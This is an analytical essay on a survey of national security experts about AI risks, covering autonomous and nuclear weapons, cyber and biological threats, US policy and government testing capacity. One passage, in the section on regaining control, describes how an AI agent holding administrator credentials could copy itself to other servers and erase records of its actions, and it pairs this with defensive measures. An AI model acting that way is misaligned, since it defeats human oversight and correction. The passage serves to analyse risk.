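Thirty-eight percent of respondents chose a highly autonomous system and 38 percent chose a general-purpose one, so respondents did not reject either property by itself. If the two preferences were unrelated, about 16 percent would have chosen a system with both (38 × 38 ÷ 88, because the four combinations of autonomy and generality total 88 percent). Only 10 percent did, so respondents seem to have objected to the combination in particular. This objection is reasonable because a general-purpose system can cause trouble in areas its designers never considered, and high autonomy removes the person who might notice.

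The question was about priorities, however, so the answers do not show that 90 percent would restrict such systems. Companies are already building them; Claude Mythos Preview is one example.

### Favoring arms control while doubting coordination

Respondents rated several ways to reduce catastrophic risk from one (not effective) to five (highly effective). Testing and evaluation ranked first, and international coordination ranked last, with 44 percent giving it a four or five. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give two figures each for testing (79 and 74 percent) and technical safeguards (74 and 69 percent), but testing leads whether the higher or lower figures are used. If "unsure" answers explain the differences, 6 or 7 percent of respondents were unsure about each measure, which is plausible.

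One advantage of testing is that a single government can require it without anyone else's consent. But a test prevents nothing unless someone has the power to stop a system that fails, and is willing to use that power when a general or a company wants the system quickly.

Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were uncertain. The other 14 people chose "Other", and most of them gave qualified support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Since only 44 percent of respondents thought coordination was effective, at least about 17 percent favored arms control without rating coordination highly.

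These answers need not conflict. One question was about weapons and the other about catastrophic risk from AI in general, which could come from a company's laboratory that no arms treaty would cover. An official who gives a treaty a one-in-five chance of success would also rate its effectiveness low, but could still favor negotiating because a war would do so much more harm than the talks.

A treaty can also do harm if the United States complies and a rival cheats. Cheating on autonomous weapons would be easy to hide because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes the view among senior military leaders that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Anyone who holds that view would want reliable verification before signing a treaty.

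Verification matters less for a ban that a country would observe anyway. Respondents who think humans must make every nuclear decision, whatever the benefits of using AI, should want the United States to follow that rule even if China did not. For them, the United States would give up nothing by signing an agreement and may gain something. Arms control is therefore more promising for nuclear decisions than for drones.

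### The government's case for speed

The Trump administration favors speed much more than the respondents did. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

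Trump argues in the memorandum that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between leading US and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. They also cite a press investigation into Russia reportedly trading combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. If American models are only slightly ahead, a two-year procurement process can last longer than the lead, so soldiers never benefit from it.

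Delay can also kill, since troops on a base with no automatic defense against drones may be in more danger than troops with an imperfect one. In much of the work the administration wants to hurry, such as translation or sorting intelligence reports, people can usually correct mistakes. Respondents chose speed of response as the main gap in the country's defenses.

The memorandum also addresses safety by requiring AI to be reliable and controllable, giving officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and calling for an AI test range. Rocco welcomed it on behalf of an advocacy group in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. However, the administration's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).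 That would make it hard to test weapons properly while fielding them faster.

The case for speed is weakest where mistakes are hardest to undo, and the January strategy's comparison doesn't account for that. The survey doesn't settle the argument either. IST's trade-off question was about developing AI, so a respondent could want companies to build new models more slowly and still want the Pentagon to adopt existing ones faster.

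### Rules for autonomous and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. A weapon within its scope needs one review before formal development and another before it enters service, though the deputy secretary may waive either for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported. The public can't see how demanding the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Legislative text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain it.

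Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, making the deadline 3 September, the day after IST published the survey. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

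The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar approach in its draft of the annual defense authorization bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that human operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of target selection. The committee also wants a database of failures and near misses. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

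Neither text would satisfy the 56 percent who want human authorization before AI kills. If an operator with a stop button watches a drone find and attack a soldier, the drone could meet the committee's standard even though nobody approved the target. The button offers little protection if the operator is watching fifty drones.

The nuclear clause comes much closer to respondents' views. The committee would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which is almost the red line that 96 percent supported. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still prepare the options for a president who has only a few minutes to choose. The clause covers only the final decision, so it also falls short of the red line on autonomous control of NC3, which 89 percent supported.

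Keeping AI out of launch decisions is already US policy, so the clause would change little at first, but it would prevent a later administration from dropping the rule without going back to Congress. The clause was not yet law in mid-October, when the full House had passed its defense bill but the Senate had only a committee version, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

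### Who draws the line

Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. The red lines on these two subjects had the least support in the survey, though narrow majorities of respondents still favored them. IST asked respondents what the limits should be, but the dispute was also about who sets them. A respondent could want Congress to ban AI in mass surveillance and still object to a company imposing the ban through a contract.

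Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the government depends on, or change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets these requirements as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is less explicit, but a company that could switch off its model to enforce its terms would plainly be in breach.

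The government is right that a supplier should not be able to shut down a system in the middle of a battle. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That is a good argument against remote control of a system already in use, but a much weaker one against a company that refuses beforehand to sell its model for a certain purpose, since the developer may know the model is too unreliable for it. Driving such companies away would also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, and the memorandum criticizes dependence on single vendors.

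The memorandum prohibits only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful". A red line would apply even to a legally approved program, so a promise to obey the law does not meet what 52 percent of respondents demanded. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service".

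Several members of Congress tried to move these decisions into law. Gillibrand, Senator Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group in the House introduced bills on military AI within months of the dispute. The Senate committee took its text mainly from another bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

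Governments at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 faced the question of whether to open negotiations on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. Shortly before the conference, Castellanos-Jankiewicz urged them to act decisively, because such weapons had killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and, in July, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The United States and Russia have long resisted binding rules.

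The American position is closer to the view of the few respondents who wanted norms before formal agreements than to the view of the 61 percent who supported arms control. However, IST did not ask whether an agreement had to be binding. There is a reasonable case for starting with norms, because governments that cannot yet agree on what an autonomous weapon is will struggle to write a treaty about it. But autonomous weapons are already killing people, and norms are easy to ignore in a war.

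Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the Pentagon's plans for a new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The Pentagon is going ahead without waiting for a treaty, so once the command exists, American negotiators will be discussing limits on weapons that it was set up to use.

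## Answers from cyber, nuclear and chemical-biological specialists

Forty-two people answered the survey's optional section on cybersecurity, 42 answered the one on nuclear weapons, and 25 answered the one on chemical and biological weapons. Each person therefore accounts for 2.4 percentage points in the first two sections and 4 points in the third. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many people answered more than one section.

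Some respondents also skipped questions within a section. For example, the five published percentages on arms control for nuclear AI (72, 62, 59, 26 and 5) are possible with 39 respondents but not with 42.

The survey report's description of the cyber group as "mostly cybersecurity experts" is doubtful, since only 16 percent of the sample named that expertise. Its description of the nuclear group as "mostly" defense and CBRN experts is more plausible, because 35 percent of the sample named defense and 15 percent named CBRN, though experts in either field may not have worked on nuclear weapons.

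### Better cyber defense, but an advantage for attackers

Of the 42 people in the cyber group, 37 (88 percent) expected AI agents to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defense, and 24 (57 percent) expected AI to tilt the offense-defense balance toward attackers. If all 42 answered both questions, at least 19 held both views.

The two views are compatible because defenders can improve a great deal and still fall behind. Suppose attackers try to break into a company 100 times a year and its defenses stop 95 of the attempts. If AI then lets the attackers try five times as often and helps the company stop a larger share, more attempts will still succeed unless that share reaches 99%.

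| | Attempts per year | Share stopped | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| With AI | 500 | 98% | 10 |

The company now misses 2 percent of attacks instead of 5 percent, but it suffers twice as many break-ins. It would have to stop 99 percent of attacks to return to five break-ins a year.

Respondents expected AI to increase the number of attempted attacks and make each one harder to stop. When asked to rank the main challenges, 68 percent put a lower barrier to entry for unskilled attackers in their top three, 57 percent put the volume of attacks, and 70 percent put attacks that happen faster than defenders can respond.

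Attackers also have less to do than defenders once AI has found a flaw. They can exploit the flaw immediately on one machine, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. A water utility, for example, may be unable to switch off its pumps for an update until the following month.

Several respondents wrote that the danger is greatest for small operators of essential services, such as rural power companies and municipal systems. They hoped AI would help these defenders with basic maintenance, but expected well-funded companies to benefit sooner. At the launch event, according to Mauro, FLI's Hamza Chaudhry called for a program to give under-resourced defenders trusted access to AI tools. Access would help most if the tools could also install fixes safely, because a utility's only technician may already know about more flaws than they can repair.

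In their executive summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents expect the balance to favor attackers "first". This implies that defenders will catch up later, but none of the published answers contains such a forecast.

Thirty-four of the 42 respondents said AI was very likely to improve every cyber defense capability on the list within five years. Half selected vulnerability discovery and repair, 48 percent selected automated threat detection, and 45 percent selected malware analysis. These lower figures are hard to interpret because anyone who chose "all" had little reason to tick the individual items as well.

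### The cyber risks respondents rated as critical

Fifty-two percent of the cyber group rated AI-assisted discovery and weaponization of software flaws a critical risk, and 90 percent rated it critical or high. AI-amplified social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, came next, with 35 percent rating it critical. Twenty-five percent gave that rating to AI-assisted reconnaissance and 23 percent to novel attack techniques.

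The low figure for novel techniques matches the written comments. One respondent doubted that AI would "break security" and expected it to exploit "the gaps endemic to most organizations". If that is right, prompt updates and well-protected backups will remain useful against attackers who use AI. The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in major operating systems fit this view less well, because even a careful organization cannot patch a flaw until a fix exists.

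Only 10 percent rated "content analysis for threat automation" critical, the lowest share for any capability listed. Report co-author Ritika Verma said at the launch that this surprised her because AI models are very good at content analysis and attackers already use them for it. The phrase is obscure, and some respondents may not have understood it. Others may have thought that sorting stolen files is common but less damaging than breaking in.

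Ninety-five percent of the group thought that current AI agents could assist experts with analysis, 92 percent thought they could discover software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82 percent thought they could match human experts on specific cyber tasks. Asked about interconnected AI systems, respondents most often chose cascading failure as the greatest risk. For example, one agent might misclassify a routine software update as an attack, and others might act on its alert and block the update across a power grid.

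### Regaining control of an AI system

IST asked the cyber group how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident. Forty-eight percent said it "depends entirely on implementation", 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were either not confident or thought it might be impossible. These figures add up to 102 percent. Rounding would explain this if 40 people answered and the four responses received 19, 11, five and five answers respectively.

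In their discussion of the key findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute the 48 and 26 percent figures to "respondents", directly after results from the whole sample. A reader would conclude that about 53 people said it depends on implementation, when the number was probably 19. They also leave out the 28 percent who were somewhat confident. A few pages later, they present the cyber group's ratings of critical risks in the same way.

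The most popular answer is correct but not very informative. An operator can switch off an agent that runs on one isolated machine. But an agent with an administrator's password could create new accounts, copy itself to other servers and delete the records of what it did, so switching off the original would not end the problem. Operators can reduce this danger by giving agents narrow permissions that expire, storing records where the agents cannot alter them, and keeping a separate way to disconnect them.

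A respondent who was confident in these precautions could still have answered that it depends on implementation, because they work only if organizations adopt them. Several respondents complained that organizations neglect basic security, which suggests that many will not adopt these precautions.

### What the cyber group said about regulation

Thirty-nine of the 42 respondents (93 percent) chose some form of standard as the most effective regulatory approach to AI cyber risks.

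| Approach | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal baselines with sector-specific rules | 15 | 36% |
| Sector-specific standards | 13 | 31% |
| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 11 | 26% |

The Institute for Security and Technology says in its press release that 93 percent favored "mandatory regulations", but the survey report uses "mandatory" only for the approach that 11 people chose. Including federal baselines, which could also be binding, would raise the number to 26, or 62 percent. The figure reaches 93 percent only if all 13 people who chose sector-specific standards also meant mandatory ones, and many industries have voluntary standards. The question was also about which approach would be most effective, which people could answer without wanting new rules.

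News reports described the regulatory preferences more accurately but attributed them to the wrong group. Cybersecurity Dive gave the correct three-way split but presented it as the view of the whole sample. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, correctly reported 93 percent support for "some form" of regulation but also attributed it to all 111 respondents.

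The 85 percent in the Russian headline is the share of the cyber group who wanted oversight before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities. In the headline, this became experts demanding oversight before companies deploy their models, which could be much later because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Judging by the group's other answers, even the deadline they chose had probably passed. The survey report introduces the 85 percent immediately after the list of what agents can do, and most of the group thought that agents could already do those things.

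### Views on AI in nuclear command systems

The nuclear group was divided on integrating current and near-term AI into NC3. Twenty-one of the 42 thought the risks outweighed the benefits, including 12 who thought they clearly did. Twelve others were neutral or had mixed views, and nine were positive.

This question covered NC3 as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes it as a "system of systems" with over 200 components, some of which already use simpler forms of AI. A program that predicts when a radio will fail is very different from one that advises the president on how to respond to an attack. When respondents rated their trust in AI for particular functions, they had some trust in it for protective functions and very little for command authority, the power to give orders. Several wrote that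 integration should begin with low-risk functions.

When respondents ranked the risks to nuclear weapons systems, 62 percent put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, the same share included automation bias under time pressure, and 52 percent included a lack of transparency. Respondents were therefore more worried about people trusting bad advice than about sabotage. Almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* supports this judgment, arguing that AI integration is under way without the necessary safety frameworks and calling for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

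Respondents disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to cap the role of AI in nuclear decisions, while others wanted the national laboratories to build more AI capability. On a separate question, respondents expected only moderate benefits from partnerships between AI developers and those laboratories.

Seventy-six percent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change. Seventy-two percent were at least moderately concerned about an arms race in AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such a race could begin if one country used AI to speed up its nuclear decisions and a rival, fearing it would have no time to respond, automated more of its own.

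Some respondents were especially worried about smaller nuclear states. A government that expects a first strike to destroy its leadership might build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates even if nobody is left to give the order. This could deter an attack, but a malfunction could start a war.

### How a false warning could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear respondents most feared the accidental use of nuclear weapons. They mentioned bad data, misinterpretation and leaders who trust AI too much. The table combines these into one possible sequence.

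| Stage | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A satellite mistakes a harmless heat source for a missile, or a hacker plants false data | A different kind of sensor detects nothing |
| Interpretation | Software classifies the signal as a missile attack | An analyst examines the original data |
| Recommendation | An AI system reports an attack without mentioning its doubts | The display shows how uncertain the result is |
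| Review | An officer with a few minutes to decide accepts the report | The officer doubts it and asks for confirmation |
| Decision | The president orders a strike before the supposed missiles land | The president waits for proof of an explosion |

A human gives the final order, so this sequence would not violate the red line on nuclear decisions that 96 percent of the full sample supported.

Independent sensors offer the best protection at the start of the sequence. If two systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. But if one AI model interprets the data from both and wrongly reports an attack one day in 10,000, the two sources will falsely appear to confirm each other 100 times as often. One respondent feared this risk of "making AI a single point of failure in warning".

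Combining data also has benefits. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a tool used by the command that watches for attacks on North America. It combines data from more than 300 sensors that previously went to separate systems, so operators can see it all together and assess threats faster. A safer design would keep these benefits and also let operators look at each source separately.

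A false warning is most dangerous during a crisis, when an attack is easier to believe. A warning system might never miss an attack but give a false alarm one day in 1,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false, so an officer who ignored one on an ordinary day could reasonably take an identical one seriously.

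In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false and did not pass it to his superiors. A future officer reviewing a false warning may find it harder to reject if it comes from an AI system that presents a polished conclusion, does not show the conflicting evidence and has been right hundreds of times before.

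Even cautious leaders could escalate a crisis without launching anything. If they put bombers on alert while waiting for confirmation, the other side's warning system could flag this as preparation for an attack. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could speed up this kind of escalation, overwhelm leaders with information, and amplify blind spots in human thinking.

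AI could also make this sequence less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. If software could rule out a space launch in ten seconds instead of three minutes, officers would have more time to check the rest of the evidence. But they might not use the time that way, because commanders could expect a faster decision instead.

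### Why respondents preferred traceable models

Several respondents in the nuclear group said they might come to trust a deterministic model whose reasoning people can trace, but would never trust a generative one. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner explain that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

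A system with a simple rule might report a launch only if a heat source is bright enough, lasts long enough and moves like a missile. After a false alarm, engineers can replay the recorded data, find the condition that failed and correct it. They can then rerun all the old recordings to check that the change causes no new mistakes.

A large language model produces text from patterns it learned in training, and may answer the same question differently another time. If asked why it reported an attack, it will give a plausible explanation that may not be the real cause of its answer. One respondent wrote that with these models "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". Checking everything would leave no time saved in an emergency. Another respondent saw no reliable way for operators to confirm the output in the time available.

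Traceability matters more than determinism, though. Developers can make a language model always give the same answer to the same input, which makes tests repeatable but leaves its reasoning just as hard to follow. The same is true of many neural networks that recognize objects in satellite images. A traceable system can also be wrong, as in Petrov's false alarm long before generative AI, because its designers may not have anticipated a harmless event that triggers its rules.

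Official US policy covers more than the launch order. Mishra and Reiner quote a 2025 statement in which US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, promised that a person will take part in every step essential to "informing and executing decisions by the President". "Informing" should include warnings and recommendations. But the promise does not ensure that this person has enough time or evidence to disagree with the machine's output.

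### Arms control for AI in nuclear systems

Asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 percent of the nuclear group supported confidence-building measures. These are steps that help rivals understand each other's intentions, such as sharing where each country uses AI in NC3. Sixty-two percent supported red lines or prohibitions on specific uses, and 59 percent supported using AI to verify treaties. Only 26 percent wanted to rely on informal norms alone, and 5 percent thought arms control should not include AI at all.

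The 62 percent for red lines is lower than the 96 percent of the full sample who wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a country can require human control on its own, and someone who supports that rule may doubt that a treaty could enforce it.

Confidence-building measures need less proof of compliance than a ban, which is probably why they are popular. If two governments describe how their warning systems work and agree to call each other after an unexpected alert, the call is useful even if neither has inspected the other's software. But a government can lie, and may have the most to hide about its riskiest systems. The United States and China have shared a norm on AI in launch decisions since a joint statement in 2024, but neither side can learn from it what the other has built.

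Respondents saw the clearest benefits of AI in monitoring compliance with nuclear agreements. One suggested that better monitoring could help lead to ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified. AI could search large numbers of seismic signals for the few that might come from a nuclear test. This is much safer than using AI for missile warning because experts would have days to examine a suspicious signal, and a mistake would lead to a diplomatic dispute rather than a decision about retaliation.

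### Chemical and biological weapons

Thirteen of the 25 people in the chemical and biological group (52 percent) thought AI favored offense, including eight who said it strongly did. Three (12 percent) thought it favored defense, six saw a rough balance and three were uncertain. In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that "only 12 percent think defense keeps pace". The correct figure is 36 percent, because the six who saw a rough balance also thought defense was keeping pace.

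Respondents were more concerned about biology than chemistry. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen biological dual-use problems, in which the same knowledge can help people cure a disease or cause one, compared with 41 percent for chemistry. One respondent explained the difference: "biology replicates and expands". A chemical attack is limited by the amount of material released, but an infectious disease can spread far beyond where it started.

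A third of respondents (about eight people) thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapon development. Another 37 percent expected this within two to three years, and 12 percent thought it was unlikely ever to happen. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey report, misquoted these figures at the launch. According to Mauro, she said that 70 percent already saw an increase in risk and that 33 percent expected one within two to three years. The 70 percent is the total for both groups.

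The mistake affects her main point, which was that respondents agreed more about this risk than the biologists she talks to, including people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Respondents largely agreed that the risk would rise by about 2029, but most did not say AI had already raised it. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, because people with laboratory experience know more about how hard such weapons are to make, though security specialists may have a better sense of who would want them.

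### Whether design or production is the main obstacle

Respondents broadly accepted that AI can already help design pathogens but disagreed about how much this matters. Some found the capability alarming and expected it to improve quickly. Others argued that a design is of little use to someone who cannot produce, store and spread the pathogen. One called design "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens".

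Both views can be right because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of obtaining a usable design and a 1 percent chance of then completing all the practical work, so its overall chance is 0.1 percent. If AI made obtaining the design certain, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. The group would still fail 99 times out of 100, and its chance could rise further only if it got better at the practical work.

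The strongest reason for concern is that AI may help with more than design. Much practical knowledge comes from experience, and an AI system that helped people understand their failures could make inexperience less of an obstacle. Skeptics can answer that written advice is a poor substitute for hands-on skill and proper equipment. Showing that a model produces good designs can't settle this disagreement, and evidence about whether AI improves what inexperienced people can do in practice would be more useful.

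Respondents also disagreed about who posed the main threat, which affects whether design or practical work is the more important obstacle. Better designs could directly help a government whose laboratories and trained staff can already do much of the practical work, but they would do little for a small group without those resources. Respondents most feared that AI would lower the barrier to entry for small groups, a risk that depends heavily on AI making the practical work easier.

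IST also asked which single application of AI would most reduce these threats. Nine people (36 percent) chose disease surveillance and early warning. Five chose AI screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and five chose faster development of medical countermeasures. Screening is the only one of the three that could stop an attack before it begins, so its modest support is surprising in a group so worried about access. Surveillance, however, works whether a disease comes from a government, a small group or nature.

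## Written answers and the October meeting of experts

Respondents also gave more than 1,000 answers in their own words, or about nine each. (One passage of the survey report counts quantitative answers toward that total, which can't be right, because 111 people answering some 70 questions would have given several thousand.) The written answers explain some of the percentages and raise concerns that the multiple-choice results do not cover.

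### How the team sorted the answers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues first used large language models to propose key points, recurring themes and major disagreements. Team members then read the full answers to check and refine the lists. This is a good safeguard against listing themes that aren't in the answers, but a weaker one against missing themes that are, because people who start with a list tend to look for what is on it. Researchers often have two people sort the answers separately and then compare results, but the team doesn't describe doing this.

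The survey report gives a rough share for only a few themes and describes the rest in words.

| Theme | How common it was, according to the survey report |
|---|---|
| AI helps analysts handle more data | "The large majority of responses" |
| AI will improve health and medicine | More than half of respondents |
| AI will speed up science | About a third, or around 30 people |
| AI will bring abundance or relief from labor | Over a quarter |
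| Slow procurement holds back military AI | Roughly a quarter of answers on constraints |
| The government underestimates the pace of AI | The most frequent answer in one passage, "near-universal agreement" in another |
| Missing expertise makes the government dependent on companies | "Many respondents" |
| The government cannot test AI independently | "A further cluster" |
| Loss of control gets too little attention | "A smaller but insistent group" |
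| No framework exists for acting on a warning sign | "Just as often" as the previous theme |

The survey report states some findings much more strongly in some places than in others. Its discussion of key findings says "respondents were clear" that no mechanism exists to act on a sign of lost control, but the detailed results attribute this view to about as many people as the "smaller" group.

Respondents made the comments on pace, dependence, reliability and testing in answer to a question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Anyone who answered had to name a gap, and people who thought their colleagues understood AI well could skip the question. The answers therefore can't establish near-universal agreement. They could also understate support for a theme, since a respondent who wrote about procurement might well have agreed about testing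 if asked.

### Pace and reliability

Respondents complained most often that the community thinks it has more time than it does. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. Others said colleagues were only starting discussions that specialists had held years earlier, and worried that planning had not caught up with AI agents. For example, an agency that spends two years on a chatbot policy may finish it when its staff already use agents that send messages and change files on their own.

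Some respondents saw the opposite mistake. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Another believed that leaders had focused so much on risk that they limited innovation. The same official can make several of these mistakes. For example, a general who has watched a model write software in minutes may expect it to work equally well on a submarine with no internet connection, but not expect next year's model to be much better.

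Other respondents objected to thinking of AI as a tool. A government can choose not to buy a tool, but if its rivals use AI to act faster, it will have less time to respond either way. In the foreword, Reiner and Shanahan treat this objection as a demand to reorganize the government, though it came from only "some responses", without details of what to reorganize. One respondent suggested more specifically that the decisive competition may be over which models become standard for governments, militaries and businesses in third countries. If so, a cheap model that anyone can download could matter more than the most capable one.

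A separate group doubted that the AI of mid-2026 was reliable enough for national security work. Many respondents saw hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, as built into the technology, and wanted experts to check AI output. One warned that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic". Another wanted to keep AI out of national security and intelligence decisions altogether.

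Checking a model's output takes more work for some tasks than others. If a model summarizes 1,000 intercepted messages and gets 1 percent of them wrong, an analyst who needs every summary to be right must reread all 1,000 messages to find the ten errors, so the model has saved no time. If the model instead picks the 50 messages most worth reading, the analyst can read the originals and won't be misled by a false summary, though the model may have passed over an important message.

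### From missing expertise to policy shaped by vendors

Tests could settle many of these disputes about what AI can do, but respondents doubted that the government could run them and feared that companies would shape policy as a result. An agency with few technical staff can't test an AI system itself, so it relies on the developer's description. The developer earns money from sales and may lose money from regulation, so it has a motive to exaggerate the benefits and play down the dangers. Officials who can't detect this may adopt policies that serve the company better than the public.

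Suppose a company tells the Pentagon that its model identifies vehicles correctly 98 percent of the time. Officials with their own test images might find that the figure holds in clear daylight but falls to 70 percent in fog. Without those images, they might buy the model and then write an industry-wide standard that requires tests only in daylight.

#### Expertise

The shortage of staff and money is real. The main federal body for testing advanced AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million. Both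 figures are far below the roughly $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now the center's acting director.

But the government can draw on expertise beyond this one center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do AI and cybersecurity work for defense agencies. Respondents' complaint about senior officials may still be right, because officials who don't know what to ask will get little help from these centers.

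Companies also depend on the government's knowledge, because a developer may know how its model works without knowing what a commander needs from it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* describes an exercise in which industry participants looked to former officials to use AI tools decisively. The former officials replied that industry had the experts and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

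#### Testing

One respondent wrote that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation". This claim was too strong even when the survey opened. In April the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and NIST has since posted assessments of two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. After the survey closed, NIST also launched a program that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such data make a test more reliable because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

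The three Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. The government needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, but if a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release it to selected partners.

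A test of hacking ability also wouldn't show whether a model misreads radar images or gives bad advice in a crisis. To find that out, the Pentagon has to test the complete system under realistic conditions, and the proposed cut to its operational testing office would make that harder. Respondents' complaint is therefore more accurate about military systems than about general-purpose models.

#### Relying on the companies' word

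The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. The government also runs its own tests, but outsiders see few of the results. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, since NIST posted the GLM-5.3 assessment after that model's release in August.

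In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. But if the results are secret too, a water utility can't use them to decide whether to trust an AI product.

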